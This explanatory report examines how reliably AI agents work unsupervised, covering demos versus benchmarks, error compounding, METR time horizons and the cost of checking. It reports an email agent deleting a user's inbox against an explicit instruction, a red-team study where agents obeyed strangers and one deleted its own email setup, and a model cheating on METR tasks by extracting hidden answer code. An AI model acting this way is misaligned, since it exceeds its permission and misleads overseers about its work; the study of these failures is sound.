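# How reliably AI agents work without supervision, and what checking their work costs

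## What AI agents are, and why one successful demonstration proves little

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. It reads a file or a web page, acts, looks at the result and picks the next action, and it can continue for minutes or days. Companies sell agents for programming, research and office work. An agent's ability to do a piece of work doesn't guarantee that anyone can safely use the result without reading it first. An incident in February 2026 shows how large that gap can be.

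Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had spent weeks trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent designed to clear inboxes, send emails and manage calendars. It did well on a test inbox. Yue then tried it on a real one, telling it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox.

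The real inbox was larger than the test inbox. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and when the record of a long session outgrows that limit, the surrounding software typically replaces the older part with a shorter summary, which developers call compaction. Ahmed (2026) writes in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the full inbox was too large for the prompts that had served as guardrails in the pilot, and Goldman reports that the agent lost the original instruction. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The safeguard was text in the agent's memory, so shortening the memory could remove it. A delete function that stayed locked until Yue pressed a key would not have had that weakness.

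OpenClaw is an example of a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, which makes published scores hard to compare. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that AI companies release coding scores with very little information about the scaffold, prompts and tools used. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The *grader*, which can be a test program, another AI model or a person, decides whether a result counts as a success.

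Yue's weeks of trial amounted to an informal benchmark in which the agent worked on one small inbox and Yue graded the results. The agent passed, and Yue learned about its *capability*, which is whether it can do a task at all or how often it succeeds on average. The real inbox required *reliability*, which means succeeding every time, holding up under small changes, and signalling when a result is likely to be wrong.

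*Checking* means reviewing an agent's output, by a person or automatically, to decide whether it can be used. The amount of checking ranges from a great deal to none. Yue meant to approve every action before the agent took it. Programmers more often let the agent finish and then review the result, which arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must merge into the shared code. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer whom Goldman interviewed, built a security system that leaves more to the agents, which investigate alerts, filter out the false ones and decide which cases to escalate. The range ends with *unsupervised work*, whose result someone uses without a person having reviewed it.

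A lot of agent-written code already gets little or no human review. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents through public data, looked at 230 agent-written pull requests merged into company-owned or reasonably popular projects and found no recorded human reviewer on 44.3%. The true share of unread code is probably lower, since a developer can read a change without leaving a review on record.

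### What a demonstration selects

Whoever demonstrates an agent chooses the task, the data and, if the demonstration is recorded, which run to show. These choices can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Yue had nobody to impress and still ended up with data that hid the problem. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer of the consultancy West Monroe, told Goldman about an agent that arranged his dry cleaning pickup by emailing the cleaner, settling a time and watching a doorbell camera to confirm the collection. The agent succeeded, but a mistake on this task would have done little harm, and Greenstein was not sure about letting an agent answer customer feedback overnight.

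The best-documented case is Devin, a coding agent that the start-up Cognition announced in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented seven successful examples of its work, including a website it built and put online, a bug it fixed in an algebra library, and a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Some readers discounted them immediately; *Introducing Devin*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes by default that all demos are heavily cherry-picked. The Upwork video drew the most criticism. Critics pointed out that the customer had asked for setup instructions, whereas Devin wrote and debugged code.

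The same announcement also reported results from SWE-bench, which were a much better guide to what Devin could do. SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains that Devin received the text of the user's report and a copy of the code, and had up to 45 minutes to fix the problem without human help. To count as solved, a problem had to pass every one of its unit tests, small programs that check how the code behaves. Devin solved 79 of a random sample of 570 problems, or 13.86%. The best earlier system working without hints had solved 1.96%, so this was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven. Readers could not have inferred that failure rate from the seven examples. To its credit, Cognition published two of the failures in detail.

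Outside users later got similar results. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work at the research lab Answer.AI and recorded 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results. *Testing Devin* (2024), from the company Liquid AI, reports one full and one partial success on ten tasks. These samples are small, and 3 successes out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

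The first two tasks that Answer.AI gave Devin both worked, and the team saw one of them, moving data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, as a glimpse of the future. Had they stopped there, their record would have been two out of two, but only one of the next 18 tasks succeeded. Husain and colleagues could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and even tasks similar to the early successes failed. Some failures were hard to spot. Devin once produced a colour theme for a web page that looked fine until someone tried to change it and found that it had no effect and the page was showing its default colours. Another time, Devin spent more than a day attempting a setup that the hosting service does not support.

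Coding agents have improved a great deal since then. Amplifying's *Devin*, a profile based on public GitHub data, counts 83,590 pull requests from Devin between 24 August and 18 October 2026, of which 58,822 (70.4%) were merged. Amplifying warns that a merge does not establish that the code was correct, and developers have had two years to learn which jobs to give Devin. Still, the 2024 version would not have come close to this rate. In December 2026 Cognition (2026) reported that Citi had given Devin to 14,000 engineers, and that newer "Devin Bots" look after a whole area of a company's software. Other firms' models have improved at least as fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists previously infeasible software migrations and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, produced in 30 hours.

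So the failure rates of 2024 and 2025 are out of date, but an agent that produces an impressive result may still not work dependably. The research group Epoch AI gives agents tasks that its own staff do regularly and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Their successors came out within weeks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither they nor four other models met the employee standard.

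### How small errors add up

Long tasks are harder than short ones partly because they have more steps that can fail, even if each step is no more difficult. Suppose a task takes n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task. The task then succeeds with probability p^n. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60% of the time.

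| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, had this calculation in mind when he told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic" over a workflow of 20. Wu wrote in 2024 that Devin could do engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". By the same formula, an agent would need a 99.93% success rate per step to finish even half of its thousand-step tasks.

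Agents do finish tasks of that length now, probably because some of the formula's assumptions don't hold. For example, it assumes that agents never correct their errors. In a run that Cognition describes, Devin followed a misleading problem report literally and added a line that used a variable before it existed. It then ran the tests, got an error, corrected the line and passed. If an agent corrects a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. If p is 95% and the agent corrects four in five errors, the effective rate is 99%, and a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%.

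An agent can fix a mistake only if something signals that it made one. When Cognition gave Devin the final unit tests along with the problem, its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100. Part of that gain came from information the tests revealed, such as the exact wording of an error message, but part came from Devin being able to see a failure and try again. An inbox gives no signal of a mistake, because the software deletes an email the owner wanted to keep in the same way it deletes junk.

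The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, but real steps share causes of failure. Yue's agent lost one instruction, and all 200 later deletions followed from that. Dependence can greatly raise or lower the overall success rate. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, the whole task succeeds in about 60% of runs. That rises to 95% if all the failures have one common cause and occur in the same runs, and falls to 50% if no two failures ever occur in the same run. The success rate per step is not enough to determine where in this range a given agent lies. The p^n formula is therefore more useful as a warning about long chains of unchecked steps than as a forecast for a particular agent.

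### One success in k runs, or success in all of them

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a whole task, for which researchers use two easily confused measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@8 above 0.9999 and a pass^8 of about 0.17, so the same agent can look almost perfect or quite unusable depending on the measure.

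When results can be checked easily and reliably, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, people can run an agent eight times and keep a result that passes. The right measure is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Someone who wants an agent to process invoices unsupervised every night needs pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. A recorded demonstration is like the first case, because the presenter checks the runs and discards the failures. An agent that succeeds in only 15% of its runs has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs.

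Agents with the same average score can have very different pass^k, the probability of succeeding in all k runs of a task. Two agents could both score 80% on a benchmark, even if the first has an 80% chance of success on each run of every task, while the second always completes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Over eight runs per task, the first has a pass^k of 0.17 and the second 0.80. The second is far easier to work with because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. In 2025, Answer.AI complained, in effect, that it could not tell which tasks Devin would complete.

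### How many successes it takes

Suppose an agent has done a job n times without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any q that would make this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A single successful run, even an honestly chosen one, is compatible with an agent that fails 19 times in 20 (the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence). Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, calculates this bound for banks that are considering agents to help check their risk models. Twelve successes without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 22%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 successes without a failure.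 If one run fails, the requirement rises to 473 runs.

Those runs have to be independent and resemble the work to come. Ahmadi Achachlouei counts variants of one test case as a cluster, because an agent that handles one will probably handle the others. By that standard, weeks of success in one small inbox count as little more than one observation, and they provide no evidence about large ones. The count also applies only to the agent that was tested. A new model or a changed scaffold can fail in new ways, so strictly the count restarts at zero after either change. Marie notes that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models in a single week of early September 2026.

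## Three views of how far agents can work alone

People who follow AI agents draw three conclusions from much the same evidence. Leaders of AI companies point to the skilled work that agents already do, and expect them to need less supervision with each release. Sceptics reply that demonstrations and headline scores overstate what agents can do reliably. A third camp, which includes economists and programmers, accepts that agents are capable but thinks people can't check their output fast enough. The camps overlap, and some of the best evidence for each view comes from people who hold another.

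### Agents already do much of the skilled work

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Even at Anthropic, it took up to a year longer. The company's model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that staff merged before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share was above 80% by May 2026, and the company reported a share of over 90% for September in a securities filing that October.

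"Wrote" here means only that Claude produced the text of the code. An engineer may have chosen the task, corrected Claude halfway through and reviewed the result. Anthropic describes its engineers as "directing and reviewing" instead of typing. The share of code Claude wrote would be the same whether engineers read every line or none, so it doesn't show how much supervision Claude needed.

A second figure comes closer to that question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means more than writing, since an engineer can decide everything about a change that Claude types, but people still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's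 own models did the rating, and they might rate a similar model's work too highly or miss decisions that engineers made away from the keyboard. The increase is therefore probably more trustworthy than either percentage, though it is meaningful only if the raters applied the same standard in both months.

The best support for the claim that agents need less supervision is Anthropic's record of how often its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over in the middle of a task. Anthropic reports that this rate fell steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended problems. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on those problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A Claude model again judged the sessions, and counted one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had started crashing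 tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

Agents have also done research with little help. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of them work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly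 to full-scale models.

It is less clear how much faster all this makes the company. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and in its October filing the company put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, which the company also thought was somewhat high. Kwa (2026), of METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, calculates from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk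 Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. That may be compatible with Kwa's estimate, since a researcher who produces twice as much may still have to wait for computing time to run experiments.

Google reports a similar trend in code but a different result on speed. AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by the time The Decoder published *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, with human developers reviewing the results. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google found no significant speedup in its AI research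 and development as a whole.

Yet on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI systems helping people to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but the two statements don't have to conflict. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a lot of the work while progress continues at the same pace as before.

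### Demonstrations overstate what agents do dependably

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made a version of this argument since long before agents existed. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that neural networks, the technology behind language models, perform well on cases that resemble their training data and unpredictably on others. In January 2025, he predicted that companies would hype agents all year but that agents would remain far from reliable outside narrow uses. That August, he judged them to have been mostly a dud.

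If Marcus is right, more training data and larger models will keep widening the range of cases familiar to an agent, but the agent will always fail without warning on some ordinary-looking cases outside that range. His remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as a calculator or a database does.

Marcus's scepticism has been a poor forecast of what AI would be able to do. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and agents now write most of the code at the companies that build them. His claim about dependability is harder to test, because if agents become dependable, he can credit the programs they run. In July 2025 he argued that models which run programs to work out their answers are already partly symbolic, and today's agents run programs all the time.

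Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are often grouped with Marcus, but their main claim is about deployment. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and methods around electric motors. They distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products with them, and getting organisations to adopt those products. They argue that the later stages depend on how fast people and institutions can change, and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument doesn't depend on any limit to what models can eventually do.

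New evidence could disprove one of these views without disproving the other. If a company released an agent that never failed on unfamiliar cases, Marcus would be wrong about neural networks, unless the agent succeeded because of symbolic parts. Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect hospitals and banks to take many years to rely on it. If hospitals and banks instead handed important decisions to today's agents within a year or two, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the pace of adoption, even if the agents remained erratic.

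Anthropic adopted AI quickly, with AI's share of its code rising from a few per cent to over 90% in about a year and a half. But an AI company is close to the ideal customer. It understands the model, can adapt its tools within days and works mainly on software, where automated tests catch many mistakes. Anthropic's experience therefore fits the claim that adoption is uneven, and is weak evidence of how soon an insurer or a hospital could follow.

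Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise how developers measure agents. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), they and three colleagues objected that benchmarks rewarded accuracy regardless of cost and often let developers tune an agent to the test. In February 2026 their group reported that agents had improved much less in reliability than in capability.

Some of the sharpest descriptions of unreliable agents come from inside the AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 447*, of the "immense brittleness and unpredictability of today's AI agents". He described an experiment called *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which 20 researchers spent a couple of weeks trying to trick agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails, with Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. To protect a secret, one agent deleted its own email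 setup because it had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret. Two others, told to answer each other's messages, did so for at least nine days. The agents also obeyed many requests from people who did not own them.

The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so the experiment can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Newer versions of both models have also come out since. The experiment does show a kind of failure that a coding score would miss, because an agent that programs well can still follow a stranger's instructions.

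In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Google engineers Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) also criticise demonstrations of new models. Most show the model building an application from an empty folder, so a working engineer learns very little about how it handles existing code. As a harder test, they had Google's model work unattended for 11 hours on a real project of about 205,000 lines, looking for ways to make the software faster. It found improvements that cut one kind of delay by about 40% in long sessions and another by 21%. The engineers reviewed its proposals, shipped two optimisations and rejected four.

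### People cannot check the output fast enough

A reader could see that overnight run as a triumph or as a four-in-six rejection rate, but for Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of UCLA, the important part would be the review. Their paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), argues that as agents take over more work, the limit on economic growth shifts from intelligence to "human verification bandwidth", the capacity of people to check results and take responsibility for them. Computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, but the cost of checking depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all.

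People who hold this view accept the rapid progress that AI companies report, but conclude that more of the agents' work will go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Checking takes longer as agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes. Competition still pushes companies to use the output, so many will skip the checks, and errors will build up unnoticed. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, quotes Catalini comparing this to a debt: "at some point, it'll come due".

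Clark liked the paper's ideas but felt "the distinct texture of AI-generated content" in places, especially in the economic sections. In the acknowledgements, they thank four AI systems for help with the manuscript and add that the human authors "provided intent and verification". Whether or not Clark's suspicion is fair, their paper is mostly theory, and its central claim needs support from people who check agents' work.

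Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, described working for days with AI on a new feature and ending up with an enormous pull request. In her team, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it and fitting it into the rest of the software. If each engineer contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024, as Anthropic's figures suggest, reviewing that took an hour a week would take 45 hours at the old pace. Engineers must therefore be reading faster, reading a smaller share of the code or leaving more of the review to machines.

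Statistical evidence also suggests that faster coding does not lead to equally faster delivery. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains on individual programming tasks led to smaller gains in finished releases. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement.

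An elasticity of 0.25 tightly limits how much AI effort alone can raise output. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, with equal weights and both starting at 1. The standard formula for such cases gives output as (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, and giving AI more weight would raise the 26% limit.

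But the "human effort" in this estimate includes deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and persuading customers to try the product, as well as checking. Flat usage may mean that users have no spare time for more apps, and faster review would not change that. Demirer and colleagues offer good evidence that people limit the gains from AI, but weaker evidence that reviewing is the main reason.

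Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the team developing Tesla's self-driving software, has explained why a product may still need checking after an impressive demonstration. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first "nine" of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the first. He said his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. If each nine takes equal work, a product that needs 99.99% reliability is about a quarter finished when it reaches 90%.

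Each additional nine of reliability also makes the remaining errors harder to find. On average, one result in ten is wrong at 90% reliability, and one in a thousand at 99.9%. If a single error would be very damaging, someone may still have to read all thousand results. But each nine takes the same amount of work and removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors, so if AI speeds up that work, reliability could improve faster than it did at Tesla.

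### What the views share, and where they part

The three camps disagree less about the present than their slogans suggest. Anthropic expects human review to "become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and says Claude lags well behind people at choosing goals. Catalini and colleagues assume agents will keep improving quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI systems to become a growing part of human work. Nobody in these debates disputes that agents write most of the new code at some leading companies, or that people there still direct and review a lot of it.

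The three views differ on six questions, the first being what it means that agents can finish ever longer tasks. Anthropic writes that the length of task agents can complete has recently been doubling about every four months, and it expects them to be able to do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. A sceptic would ask what success rate this assumes, because an agent that completes a week's work only half of the time leaves its owner with a lot to check.

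Marcus's argument implies that agents will remain inconsistent and keep failing in unexpected places. If so, a higher average score would mean fewer failures, but an agent's owner still wouldn't know which tasks not to give it or where to look for failures.

Reviewers can also reject work that passes its tests. Anthropic's success rates depend on a Claude model's judgement, and many benchmarks depend on automated tests. Google's engineers rejected four of the six proposals from their overnight optimisation run, even though the project had nearly 17,000 unit tests. A rejected change isn't necessarily faulty, as a small gain in speed may not justify more complicated code, but the agent's owner has to pay for the review either way.

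The optimistic figures provide the least evidence about how much output people need to check and how much time they save after checking it. The share of code that AI writes measures neither. Google's 88% figure is more informative, but it includes changes that needed a person's help and leaves out the hours that help took.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI can check the work of other AI. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is a gain, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut" because two similar systems may share the same blind spots. In that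 case, a second model's approval is much weaker evidence that the work is correct than it seems. But AI review could quickly ease the shortage of human attention if the reviewers make sufficiently different mistakes from the agents they review.

The amount of checking that agents' work needs also affects the returns on investment in AI. An agent that needs little checking can replace hours of skilled labour for the price of computing power. If an expert has to check every result, the agent is worth only the time it saves that expert, even if its best work is excellent.

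## How long a task agents can finish

The usual evidence that agents can finish increasingly long tasks is a chart from the evaluation group METR. It shows each model's *time horizon*, the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. Forecasts of agents doing weeks of work on their own mostly extend this chart's trend.

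### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, following the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The task set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and software can score it as passed or failed.

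As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent then gets six independent runs at each task. METR searches for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, and several people review the suspicious ones. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is one half. Solving for the length at which the success rate is p gives

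t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%, which makes β about 0.59. On that curve Opus 4.6 has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

### The trend so far

METR's first version of the chart, from March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 METR enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and measured 14 models again. The estimated doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gives them, were:

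| Models released | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row shows almost no change partly because the January version reuses the old measurements for models from before 2023. Growth seems to have sped up on both task sets, but by different amounts. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while 89 days means 17 times. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

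The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1.8–21 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2.8–12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |

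The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

In June 2026, METR detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR (2026) considers none of these figures robust. For unsupervised work, the strictest count is the sensible one, and it may still be too high, because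 an owner who doesn't check the work would mistake a cheating run for a success.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to an article in The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier trend, since a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours in August.

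This growth surprised even people at METR. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, she thought that forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The November results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even there, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

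### How far to trust the numbers

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although people can take very different amounts of time to do the same task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3. In one of METR's own checks, leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

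The growth rate is steadier because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. But some errors could change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, for example, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks compared with the easier ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

A task that takes a person ten times as long isn't always much harder for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

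This probably exaggerates the growth since 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. It can't explain the growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, already had a horizon of about an hour, which is beyond the flat stretch. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later.

### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in an agent's time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily run unattended for 16 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go. They can also run for a long time and achieve nothing, as Devin did with its impossible setup.

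Such an agent also can't do two days of somebody's job. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code might need much less time for the same task. Most jobs also involve other people and results that software can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

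The 50% is also an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The dispute over the 50% threshold

Few people would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time. Gary Marcus has asked for horizons at 95%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but it doesn't measure a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects stricter ones to do the same.

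A similar trend means similar growth, and the horizon itself could still be far shorter. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for estimating how much shorter. Suppose that for every minute of work a task would take a person, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

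P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the p^n formula for a chain of steps, with minutes in place of steps. The length at which success is p is now h × ln(1/p)/ln 2. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 16 × 0.322, or about 5.2 hours, and the 99% horizon is 16 × 0.0145 hours, or about 14 minutes. METR's logistic curve gives much shorter times if it falls as gradually as Opus 4.6's did:

| Success rate | Ord's constant failure rate | Logistic curve with Opus 4.6's slope |
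|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5.2 h | 1.6 h |
| 95% | 1.2 h | 7 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 25 s |

The last two rows of the right-hand column are extrapolations, and the 25-second figure is probably too low. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR notes that a few such failures make the fitted curve too shallow. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

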